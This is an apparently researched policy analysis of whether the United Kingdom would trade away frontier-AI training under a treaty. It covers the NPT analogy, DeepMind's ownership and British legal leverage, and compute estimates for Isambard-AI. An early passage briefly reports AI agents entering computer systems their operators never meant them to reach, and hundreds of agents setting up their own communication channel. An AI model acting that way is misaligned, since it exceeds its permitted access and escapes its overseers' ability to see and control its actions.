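# Would the United Kingdom Give Up Building Frontier AI? Its Incentives to Accept or Refuse

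## What would it mean for Britain to accept non-frontier status?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a handful of companies can train. A state has non-frontier status if it does not train such models, whether because it cannot, has chosen not to or has promised not to. Nearly every state is in that position today. Some proposals for an international AI agreement would formalize it. A few states would keep the most advanced systems, while the rest would promise not to build any and would get access to the models, a share of the benefits and a voice in the rules. The United Kingdom is an awkward case for such a scheme because it has a strong research base and a well-regarded government testing body but little of the hardware that frontier training needs.

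### Who builds frontier models

Compute means both the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models and the work that hardware does. It is measured in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Tony Blair's policy institute, estimates that about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, 15 per cent is in China and the remaining tenth is elsewhere, mostly in Europe. Only 32 countries host data centres built for AI. The paper concludes that training a frontier model is not feasible for most states.

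At the end of 2026, the strongest models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Chinese developers some months behind. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, is headquartered in London, which complicates Britain's position.

Governments care who has frontier models because of what the models can now do. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI for the British government, found that the length of cyber tasks the models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, reported the finding to Parliament in September, in a statement that also covered a series of accidents (Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026)). Over the summer, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had got into real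 computer systems that their operators never meant them to reach. One group of several hundred agents had set up its own communication channel. A state that reads such reports may want the technology for itself and may also want fewer places where a dangerous version could appear. A treaty limiting who trains frontier models is meant to serve both aims.

### Three forms of non-frontier status

A country may have no national developer at the frontier. It may adopt a policy of not pursuing one. Or it may promise other states by treaty that nobody on its territory will train a model above some limit, most naturally one set in FLOP.

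Britain already has no national developer at the frontier, if Google DeepMind counts as American. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) assumed in July that the frontier models, and most of the compute, are in the United States. Some British firms would dispute this. Flower Labs, a Cambridge University spinout, launched a model in September that it pitched as "competitive" with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tech.eu's *Cambridge University spinout launches AI model "competitive" with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In June the startup Cosine announced a "sovereign frontier" model, to be trained on the British supercomputer Isambard-AI using compute awarded by the government. Its intended uses included money-laundering checks, legal document review and hospital administration, according to City AM's *Britain’s first sovereign AI model secures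 blue-chip backing*. But a company's own description of its model is weak evidence that it matches the American leaders, and "sovereign" here refers to where the model is trained and run, not how capable it is.

Policy is less clear. In January 2026 an MP asked the government what it thought of a "Sovereign Frontier Lab", in effect a national laboratory to compete with the American companies. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that Britain would secure access to the best global models and build capability at home "where it matters most". He neither promised such a laboratory nor ruled one out. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, took a similar position in April. She said AI sovereignty for Britain meant reducing over-dependence and increasing resilience, which is a much looser test than being able to do without foreign models. *Britain must shape AI future*, in The European,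 reported that she also rejected calls, some of them from Parliament, to slow AI development.

The government has changed since then and the language has become more ambitious. In a September statement, Narayan called for a Britain that "develops, deploys, and benefits from the most advanced AI". Taken literally, that rejects non-frontier status, but in practice Britain follows a non-frontier policy without having declared one. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) describes the first two contracts from a £180 million scheme to buy from British AI companies, which ministers announced on 2 December. Arondite gets £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces swap one AI model for another. Doubleword gets £2 million to run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on British infrastructure for government use. Both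 contracts help Britain use other people's models more independently, without bringing it closer to training a frontier model of its own.

Britain has made no treaty promise to forgo frontier AI, and such a promise would go well beyond a domestic policy. It would be more likely to outlast the government that made it, because a prime minister can reverse a policy quickly, while leaving a treaty usually requires formal notice, which alarms the other signatories. It would also apply to private companies, which can still train what they like in Britain if ministers merely decline to fund a national laboratory. Because a treaty limit would have to cover those companies, including American-owned ones, Parliament would probably have to legislate and somebody would have to inspect the data centres. Finally, other governments could plan around a treaty, whereas they have little reason to offer Britain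 anything in return for a policy it might drop next year.

### The bargain and its nuclear model

The usual model for such an agreement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It has two tiers of members. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other parties join as non-nuclear-weapon states, promising never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepting inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civil nuclear technology and requires parties that can help them develop it to do so. All parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, also undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

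Britain has spent more than half a century in the upper tier of that system, so its officials know from the inside how the upper tier behaves. In an AI version, Britain would probably have to consider the lower tier. Non-nuclear states have complained for decades that the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept their side of the bargain on disarmament. Such bargains are generally vulnerable to this problem because a state gives something up when it signs, while the states that promised benefits in return deliver them over many years and can stop.

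An AI agreement would copy the nuclear treaty only in part. The treaty classifies states by whether they had set off a nuclear explosion before a certain date, which nobody can dispute. The AI frontier moves every few months, so negotiators would need either a fixed limit that soon looks low or a moving one that somebody has to keep setting. Non-nuclear states get reactors and isotopes but not the use of a bomb, whereas a non-frontier state would get to use the restricted technology itself. That makes the AI offer more generous but also easier to withdraw. A reactor stays where it was built, though it may need foreign fuel. A frontier model normally runs on its owner's computers, and the owner or the owner's government can cut off a customer's access. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to two new American models, which Chatham House noted with some alarm.

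A partial example of the trade already exists. According to Song and colleagues, a partnership with the United States gives the United Arab Emirates secure access to American frontier compute in exchange for accepting export controls and limits on its work with China. The Emirates gave up some choice of partner but kept the right to train models, and giving up that right would be a much larger concession.

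### Has anyone made Britain an offer?

Nothing on the public record up to early December 2026 shows that anyone has offered Britain access or benefits in return for a promise not to train frontier models. *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a House of Commons written question and answer from 3 December, is the most recent official account of talks with Washington. David Reed, a Conservative MP, asked whether the Foreign Secretary had talked to the Americans about Anthropic's pause on its next model and about proposals to let the US government halt AI development on safety grounds. Chris Elmore, answering for the Foreign Office, replied that the two countries discuss AI regularly and that AISI tests the most capable models before their release. He mentioned no such offer, but an answer like this might leave out private talks, so the omission only suggests that no offer has been made.

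Britain's own diplomacy has a different aim, a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, wants to agree it during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out the compact's four guardrails on 30 November. People must be able to control AI systems and step in when they go wrong; developers must be open about risks and report incidents; independent experts must be able to check the systems; and the public must be able to trust that AI serves good ends. A country could accept all four and still train the largest models it can afford.

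Burnham came closer to the logic of a two-tier system when he told the Liaison Committee, the panel of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that developers should "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors" and keep them from bad ones (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He was speaking about who gets to use the models, and he presumably counts Britain among the good actors. But once governments accept that only some actors should have a technology, they have to decide who chooses those actors.

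Any offer would go to a part of the British state that is only a few months old. Until July, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Rishi Sunak created in 2023, was responsible for AI. By 21 July, Burnham's government had confirmed that it was abolishing the department and giving the AI minister a place at cabinet (The Stack, 2026). According to the UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI all moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and digital government to the culture department. A new AI Taskforce sits in the prime minister's office. Its chair is Patrick Vallance, the former science minister, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). In November,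 Burnham added a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs himself.

Narayan, who held the AI brief at a lower rank under Starmer, now works jointly for the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet*. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, thinks this is a mistake. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, she objected that the minister once had a single department behind him and now has duties split between two, neither of which runs the government's digital service. She is mostly worried about getting AI into public services. The new arrangement may help with a treaty decision, because the officials who want AI for growth and those who test it for danger now answer to the same centre of government, and the prime minister could settle an argument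 between them quickly.

### Why refuse to sell what you are not using?

If a state with no frontier AI programme promises not to start one, it gives up the option to do so later. That option can be valuable even if starting today would be foolish.

In an invented example, a national programme costs £20 billion and would be worth £100 billion if it succeeded. Its chance of success is one in ten, so it returns £10 billion on average, and a sensible treasury would not fund it. Now suppose there is a one-in-four chance that, within five years, a discovery makes frontier training much easier to master and raises the chance of success to one in two. The programme would then return £50 billion on average, a gain of £30 billion after costs. If the discovery never comes, the state spends nothing. The right to wait and see is therefore worth a quarter of £30 billion, or £7.5 billion, even though the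 programme is not worth funding today, and a government that signed that right away for less would be making a poor deal.

That sum leaves out the possibility that a foreign government cuts off Britain's access. Britain would then most need models of its own, but it would have promised not to build them. MPs on the Commons science and technology committee warned in July that British scientists could lose key technologies "at a whim", as reported in Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). A withdrawal clause would help only a little. The nuclear treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice, which is too little time to assemble the chips, staff and experience for a frontier training run.

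The argument for selling uses the same calculation with more pessimistic estimates. If the discovery is very unlikely, or would help the leaders as much as everyone else, the option is worth almost nothing. It may also be losing value each year as the leaders pull further ahead, in which case it is better to sell while someone still wants it. Chatham House is critical of dependence on Washington, but holds that Britain cannot and should not try to out-build the United States or China. Song and colleagues expect many countries to gain far more from using AI widely than from joining the race to train it. On either view, a state might do well to give up the right to build frontier AI, if it will never use it, in exchange for something it needs every day.

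Frontier states might even pay Britain more to give up the right to build frontier AI than the right is worth to Britain. An agreement to limit frontier training fails if companies can move their training runs to a country that has not signed, so these states would want even countries that pose no competitive threat to sign, especially those with good universities and stable laws. But they have less reason to pay Britain if they are sure it will never build a frontier model anyway. As its prospects of building one worsen, Britain should therefore be more willing to sell the right, but it will have less power to set the price.

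Britain already has much of what it would be offered for giving up frontier AI. British companies and ministries pay to use American models, and AISI tests new ones before release, though Britain has not promised to stay out of frontier development. More of the same access would be a weak reason to make a permanent commitment. Britain has no assurance, however, that this access will continue if Washington wants to end it.

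## Does Google DeepMind make Britain a frontier AI state?

Britain would worry less about losing access to American models if it had a frontier laboratory of its own. Google DeepMind began in London, and its researchers help to build Gemini, Google's family of frontier models. But an American company owns it, and the executive in charge of Gemini works in California. Britain therefore has frontier researchers on its territory but no say in what Google does with their work beyond its ordinary laws.

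### From London start-up to part of Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in 2010 to build general AI, a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Hassabis and Legg had met at University College London. Such research needs a great deal of money, and in 2014 the founders sold the company to Google for about $500 million. *Book Review*, an essay on the DeepMind book *The Infinity Machine*, gives that price and reports that the founders attached conditions to the sale, including a degree of independence from Google.

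DeepMind's managers later tried to give that independence a legal basis. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which relays a Wall Street Journal story, reports that their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure that non-profit groups use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021 and left oversight of DeepMind's work to an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives. The managers could not force Alphabet to agree, because it owned all the shares.

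In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its Californian AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both. Hassabis explained in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that the merger was meant to combine the researchers' talent with Google's computing power and to simplify decisions. For a while this arguably gave London more influence than it had when DeepMind was a semi-independent research outpost, because the head of all Google's frontier work was based there.

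That ended on 5 August 2026. Hassabis gave up day-to-day management to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, as he and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had worked at DeepMind for 13 years, took over Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, and reports to Pichai. In November, the Prime Minister's Office correctly described Hassabis as the chair of Google DeepMind. Burnham had telephoned him that weekend to press him about the pace of progress, but by then Hassabis was an adviser on Gemini and Kavukcuoglu ran it.

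Kavukcuoglu works at Google's headquarters in Mountain View. Semafor's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* had reported the plan for him to leave London more than a year before, in June 2025. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important coding project, has also moved to California. It attributes the reorganisation to the frustrations of running one laboratory on two continents.

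Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that power was moving to Mountain View. A Google spokesperson denied it, and said that much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* gives two explanations for the change. Google's is that Hassabis wanted to get back to science, and the other, which the outlet calls informed speculation, is that Kavukcuoglu outmanoeuvred him. Which one is right hardly matters for Britain. Google may well keep a large and fairly independent research office in London, but the chain of command for its frontier models is now entirely in Mountain View.

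### Who controls the laboratory's work

Alphabet owns DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company, through an English holding company, DeepMind Holdings Limited. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* might suggest British ownership, because the holding company replaced Alphabet as the listed controlling party in November 2019. But the British company's 2024 accounts, DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*, name Alphabet as the ultimate controlling party. They list two directors, neither of whom is Hassabis.

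DeepMind's accounts show that it works as a contractor for the rest of Alphabet. All of its £1,325 million turnover in 2024 came from research and development for other companies in the group, which pay its costs plus a margin, and it does not sell Gemini to anyone.

Under contracts like these the customer usually owns the results, so another Alphabet company probably owns Gemini's weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, though public records don't settle this. The patent database IPqwery's *DeepMind Technologies Limited* lists about 418 patent records that name the British company as owner, so it formally owns some intellectual property. Those records don't show who owns the weights, because a patent covers a method and weights are a computer file that its holder keeps secret. The British company's balance sheet shows no models, but this is weak evidence that it owns none,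 because it writes off research costs as it incurs them. Even if it did own the weights, Alphabet could tell it what to do with them. British ownership would matter mainly because it would give British ministers and courts an asset to act on.

Google does not train Gemini on machines run by DeepMind, its British company. DeepMind reported using 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating in 2024, an average of about 840 kilowatts, while a frontier training run draws tens or hundreds of megawatts. The company's tangible assets were worth £176,000, all of it in furniture and fittings, and its computing equipment had a book value of zero.

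Google controls the release and use of DeepMind's models. In April 2026 it agreed to let the US Defense Department use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, and Nolan reports that a member of the laboratory's safety team resigned over the deal in June. Senior researchers inside the company could not stop an American military contract, so the British government is unlikely to stop one by asking.

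DeepMind made a pre-tax profit of £230.8 million in 2024 and recorded a British tax charge of £57 million, of which about £28 million was tax for current years and the rest deferred. But that profit is a margin of roughly a fifth on research costs, so it would stay about the same however much Gemini made or lost for Alphabet. The Treasury probably gets more from income tax on DeepMind's wages. The company put staff and related costs at £1.01 billion. If, as a rough guess, three-quarters of that went on pay that Britain taxes at 45 per cent, the income tax would be about £340 million, six times the corporate tax charge.

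Other Alphabet companies formally employ all of these people. An encyclopedia article, *Google DeepMind*, puts the whole laboratory at about 6,000 staff in 2025 and lists research centres in the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Switzerland as well as London, so the London figure must be smaller. Britain still has a stronger claim over the London staff than over any other part of DeepMind, because they live there and, unlike an AI model, cannot be copied to a server in the United States.

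### What British law could compel

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives ministers their strongest power. It lets them examine a deal that gives someone control over a company or an asset, and block it, unwind it or attach conditions if it threatens national security. They could therefore intervene if Alphabet tried to sell DeepMind. Assets include software, designs and trade secrets, so the Act would probably also cover a transfer of model weights, even between two companies in the same group. In 2022 ministers used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

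However, the Act applies only to deals, and only to those made since November 2020. Google bought DeepMind more than six years before that. The Act does not let ministers order Google to train a model in Britain, delay a release or keep an office open. It also does not apply when scientists resign and take their knowledge elsewhere. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left DeepMind's London office for Anthropic in June, along with two colleagues from the same protein-folding project.

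Export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. A company needs a licence to send listed military or dual-use technology out of Britain, including by email. Ministers can add items to the list, and could in principle add the weights of frontier models. Arm, the Cambridge chip designer, is a partial British precedent. It reportedly held back its most powerful designs from Chinese customers in 2022 because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse licences. But an export control can only stop something from leaving. It cannot retrieve weights that are already in America or give the British government the right to use them. A control wide enough to cover research know-how would also cut London staff off from their colleagues in Mountain View, and Google would then have little use for the London staff.

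Employment law gives DeepMind's staff some power, but it gives the British state none. DeepMind employees in London began a union drive in May 2026, which Nolan calls the first formal attempt at a frontier laboratory. Google refused to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service. If enough staff support the union, an official body can order Google to recognise it, but Google would only have to bargain over pay, hours and holidays and could keep selling Gemini to the Pentagon. An employer that plans to make 100 or more people redundant at one site must start consulting at least 45 days before the first dismissal, which would delay the closure of a London office by about six weeks.

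Data protection law is narrower in subject but harder to avoid. It applies to any company that offers services to people in Britain, so Google could not escape it by moving its staff. The Information Commissioner can demand documents, fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover and order it to stop using personal data unlawfully. In 2017 the Commissioner found that a London hospital trust, not DeepMind, had broken the law by giving the company the records of 1.6 million patients. Data protection law does not limit how capable or dangerous a model may be.

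As a customer, the government can propose any contract terms it likes, but Google can refuse them. Contracts could require Google to keep British data in Britain, give notice before withdrawing a model, or let officials audit a service. ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, wants public buyers to ask whether each purchase builds British capability or deepens dependence. That would be sensible, but a contract for office software does not give the government a say in Google's next training run.

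None of these laws requires Google to show a new model to AISI before releasing it. In November Burnham still had to ask the companies to be transparent, and he offered AISI's help with testing instead of ordering them to accept it. Parliament could pass a law requiring companies to show AISI their new models before release. It would work best if, like data protection law, it applied to everyone who sells models in Britain, because a duty that fell only on companies doing research in Britain would give Google a reason to do the research somewhere else.

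### The partnership agreement

The government has tried to get by agreement some of what it cannot order Google DeepMind to do. In December 2025 the two signed a memorandum of understanding that neither can enforce in court. The company said it would give British scientists priority access to several of its scientific models, including tools for genetics, weather forecasting and algorithm design. It also planned to open an automated laboratory in Britain in 2026 to look for new materials such as superconductors. The two sides agreed to explore using Gemini in schools and public services, and DeepMind and AISI were to do more safety research together.

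These are useful, and the laboratory will be in Britain, but the agreement gives Britain no model weights, no guaranteed supply of Gemini and no say in release decisions. ai@cam complains that Britain's deals with large technology companies provide access to technology without building the capacity to make it, and the complaint applies to this agreement. It suggests that future partnerships should require companies to transfer knowledge and develop systems jointly with British institutions. Google already has a good reason to share scientific tools with British researchers, who find new uses for them, but it has much less reason to teach Britain how to train a rival to Gemini.

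### Universities, Arm and the new laboratories

If DeepMind does not count, Britain might still have the talent to build a frontier laboratory. Four of its universities (Imperial, Oxford, Cambridge and University College London) were in the top ten of the 2026 QS world rankings, and two of DeepMind's founders met in a London research unit. The difficulty is paying the graduates. OpenAI's British company had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). Share awards are worth more when a company's valuation rises, so a typical salary is far lower than that average. Still, the government's £180 million scheme for buying from British AI companies would cover OpenAI's London staff costs for only about eight months.

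Arm, a chip designer still headquartered in Cambridge, is the other company that comes up. Nearly every smartphone uses its processor designs, and so do many of the chips that manage AI servers. The Japanese group SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 for £24 billion and kept about 90 per cent of the shares when it listed the company on New York's Nasdaq exchange in 2023. Arm earns its money by licensing designs to other companies, and the specialised chips that do most of the computation in frontier training come from Nvidia and Google. Britain could use export controls to create difficulties for Arm's customers, at great cost to Arm, but it could not turn Arm into a supplier of training chips.

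A country can have a rich AI industry without anyone in it training general-purpose frontier models. Britain's private AI companies worth more than $1 billion had a combined value of £41 billion in June, and the sector had more than tripled in value in a year, as Koopman (2026) reported in *Nscale and ElevenLabs power £41bn AI boom as Britain cements unicorn crown*. But Nscale builds data centres, and ElevenLabs makes synthetic voices. Isomorphic Labs, a London company that grew out of DeepMind, has the same parent and is also led by Hassabis, builds models that design medicines. It was reportedly seeking a valuation of up to $50 billion in October, according to Koopman (2026) in *Google DeepMind's London AI drug spinout eyes $50bn valuation*.

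Ineffable Intelligence has more general ambitions. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left in 2026 to found it and raised $1.1 billion in seed capital, as The Straits Times reports. Silver has argued that AI will go furthest by learning through trial and error, not mainly from human writing. If that is right, a new company might reach the frontier without first repeating everything that Google and OpenAI have done. A discovery like that would make Britain's option to build frontier AI worth keeping. But Ineffable has far less money than Google, which planned to spend up to $205 billion on capital projects in 2026, or Ineffable's entire seed round about every two days. Ineffable could also sell itself to a larger company, as DeepMind did to Google four years after it began. Ministers could now block such a sale, but Ineffable would still have to find another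 investor.

### What a promise would ask of London

If Britain promised to stay out of frontier AI, the treaty's definition of the banned activity would determine what Google's London staff had to give up.

If the promise covered only training runs on British soil above some number of FLOP, DeepMind could carry on almost as before, designing models in London while Google trained them abroad, as Google seems to do now. Britain would lose little by signing, at least as far as DeepMind is concerned, and other governments would gain little beyond an assurance that no large training run would take place in Britain.

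A stricter treaty would cover people. It might forbid anyone in Britain to do frontier research, or forbid frontier states to help others do it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a rule of the second kind, which forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to help any other state make a bomb. If an AI agreement copied that rule without adjustment, and counted the United States as a frontier state but not Britain, it could bar Google from sharing its frontier methods with its own London office. OpenAI and Anthropic would have the same problem with their staff in the city. Negotiators could write an exception that treated researchers at an American company as part of the American programme wherever they lived. The United States might want inspections and security vetting in return, and Britain would then be hosting frontier work under someone else's rules, much as it does now.

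If the treaty made no exception, many of the researchers would probably leave Britain. Google has already moved some of Gemini's leaders to California for ordinary commercial reasons, and a legal ban would give it a much stronger reason to move people. Some would stay because of family, difficulty getting American visas or a liking for London, and they could turn to drug discovery or other work that the treaty allowed. Britain would lose part of the income tax and, over time, the experienced people a national laboratory would have to hire if the treaty collapsed.

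The frontier states would gain least from a British promise in the case of DeepMind, because the US government can already regulate its owner, Google. They would gain more in the case of companies such as Ineffable, which are not American-owned and which Britain may be the only government able to bind. But these companies are easy to move, because at this stage they consist mainly of researchers and money. If Britain signed and few others did, Ineffable could relocate to any country outside the agreement. If nearly everyone signed, its founders could legally train a frontier model only in the frontier states, which would then also get its researchers.

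## Could Britain train a frontier model of its own?

Britain could not train a frontier model on the public machines it has today. Its largest AI computer, Isambard-AI, would need about seven years to repeat the training of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The government plans to expand public compute twentyfold by 2030, which would cut the time to a few months, but by then the leaders will be training much larger models. Britain has a better chance of producing a useful model some way behind the frontier, though even that would cost more than ministers have so far agreed to spend.

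### Britain's public machines

The power supply determined the size of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer on the edge of Bristol, according to McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024) in *Isambard-AI*. The University of Bristol offered to host 3,000 AI chips in July 2023. The government asked for as many as the site's 5-megawatt supply could run, and the suppliers, HPE and Nvidia, fitted in 5,448. The hardware cost over £200 million, and running it for its expected life of five to six years brings the total to over £300 million. The designers estimate that it multiplied the computing power available for AI in Britain by about 30.

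Isambard-AI provides most of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a national programme that gives researchers free time on powerful computers. The programme's other site is Cambridge, where the government spent £36 million on a sixfold upgrade, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). That upgrade appears to have produced Zenith, a machine that opened in June.

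DSIT, the science and technology department that Burnham has since abolished, published the *UK Compute Roadmap* in 2025. The roadmap promised over £1 billion to raise the AIRR from 21 exaFLOP per second in 2025 to 420 by 2030. One exaFLOP is a billion billion operations. The roadmap reserves part of this capacity for AISI and for companies supported by the government's Sovereign AI programme. Other researchers, public bodies and businesses apply for the rest. A frontier training run would require nearly all of them to give up access for months. The roadmap also says that Britain's private data centres are not built on the scale that frontier training needs.

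### The size of a frontier training run

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The leading companies seldom publish such figures, so there have probably been larger runs. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos and for an OpenAI model codenamed Spud. The post assumes that a company used about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months at 40 per cent of their rated speed, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁷. Another post on the forum, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives the same figure for Mythos 5 and expects 2 × 10²⁸ for a model in 2028. These are outsiders' estimates, but they are not high compared with the recent trend. Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which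 would put the largest run of mid-2026 at about 2.5 × 10²⁷.

AI data centres have grown too. The largest by power, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, draws about 1,037 megawatts, roughly 200 times Isambard-AI's power limit, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes a site in Memphis, Tennessee, with the computing power of 1.1 million H100 chips and a capital cost of $35.8 billion. Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two weeks. In August 2024 the most powerful site in the world had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*.

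### How long would Isambard-AI take?

The length of a training run is the total number of operations divided by the number the machine actually performs each second. Each of Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips can in theory do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, so the whole machine can do 5.4 × 10¹⁸. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and 40 per cent of the theoretical speed is normal for a large run. At that rate, 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 230 million seconds, or 7.3 years.

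Isambard-AI would reach the end of its planned life before the run finished. Nobody would start such a run anyway, because a developer who waited a few years could finish sooner with better chips and methods. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* uses this reasoning to estimate how long a run can sensibly last.

The government's figure makes Isambard-AI look about four times faster, because 21 exaFLOP per second across 5,448 chips is about 3,850 trillion operations a second for each chip, not 990 trillion. A factor of two comes from precision. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues give the 21 exaFLOP figure for 8-bit numbers, which are less exact than 16-bit numbers and which the chip processes twice as fast. The remaining factor of two is almost certainly sparsity. Nvidia's chips can skip some of the arithmetic if half the numbers in a model are zeros in a regular pattern, and the company advertises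 a doubled speed for that case, but developers rarely train large models this way. *My picture of the present in AI* gives about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second for an H100, which is half the speed the government's figure implies, as expected without sparsity.

The 2030 target of 420 exaFLOP per second seems to use the same measure, since it is exactly 20 times the 2025 figure. In 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, that is 105 exaFLOP per second. The table applies the 40 per cent assumption to both machines.

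| Training run | Isambard-AI | Whole AIRR in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | 7.3 years | 4.5 months |
| Mythos 5, outside estimate (1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP) | 19 years | 12 months |
| A 2028 model, outside forecast (2 × 10²⁸ FLOP) | about 290 years | 15 years |

Training in 8-bit numbers would halve every time in the table. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that most frontier developers now do this, so the halved figures may be fairer. Even then, Isambard-AI would need more than three and a half years to train Grok 4. The 2030 resource could train a 2026 model in about six months, which is a respectable time.

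But the whole AIRR probably can't work on one model, although the 2030 column is calculated as if it could. Training needs chips that exchange results constantly over very fast connections. The AIRR will be several computers in different places plus rented cloud capacity, and DSIT wants chips from several manufacturers, which makes them even harder to combine. Even as a single machine, it would have the computing power of only about 106,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had nearly that much at the end of 2023 and the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s two years later.

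### What the money buys

The government's main vehicle for backing AI companies is the £500 million Sovereign AI fund. It normally invests between £1 million and £10 million in a company, and it can also award time on the national supercomputers. UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* offers each startup up to a million chip-hours, equivalent to using all of Isambard-AI for just under eight days. On the assumptions above, that comes to 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/350 of the compute used to train Grok 4. The fund's priorities include new kinds of general model, but it is looking for approaches that "don't require hyperscaler budgets", meaning the budgets of the giant cloud companies. It hopes to find a cheaper way to build good models, as Ineffable Intelligence does, rather than to fund a British copy of OpenAI.

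DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) sets out a larger sum, £1.1 billion of public and private money. Of this, £750 million is for a new AIRR supercomputer, including £400 million for specialised chips. Most of the rest is for research, training people and a venture fund. The "£1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan" reported in the press after Burnham took office is probably the same money, since SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* gives the same total and the same £750 million for a supercomputer. Edinburgh is getting a separate £750 million supercomputer, for scientific simulation as well as AI. Construction began in June, according to EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026).

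The new AIRR machine would be poorly suited to a frontier training run even if it were much bigger. DSIT wants it to mix different types of chip and to be good at inference, which means running a model after training. The first £150 million of the chip budget is promised for new inference chips, partly to give British designers a first customer. That is a reasonable industrial policy, since inference will probably account for most demand for compute, but it does little for training.

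The state's investments in companies follow the same pattern. In August the Sovereign AI fund joined a $100 million round for Callosum, a Cambridge company whose software spreads AI work across different kinds of chip, according to Dina's *Callosum raises $100m to make AI workloads cheaper* (2026). In November the state bought into Fractile, which designs inference chips in London and Bristol, in a funding round of more than £500 million that valued the company at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). If these companies do well, Britain will own part of the supply chain that everyone's models depend on. That might give it more bargaining power than a second-rate model would, but Britain still would not have a frontier model.

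OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is about £37 billion at the exchange rate in Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026). DSIT expects spending on the AIRR to reach a little over £300 million in 2029, so OpenAI's commitment for 2026 is roughly 120 times as large.

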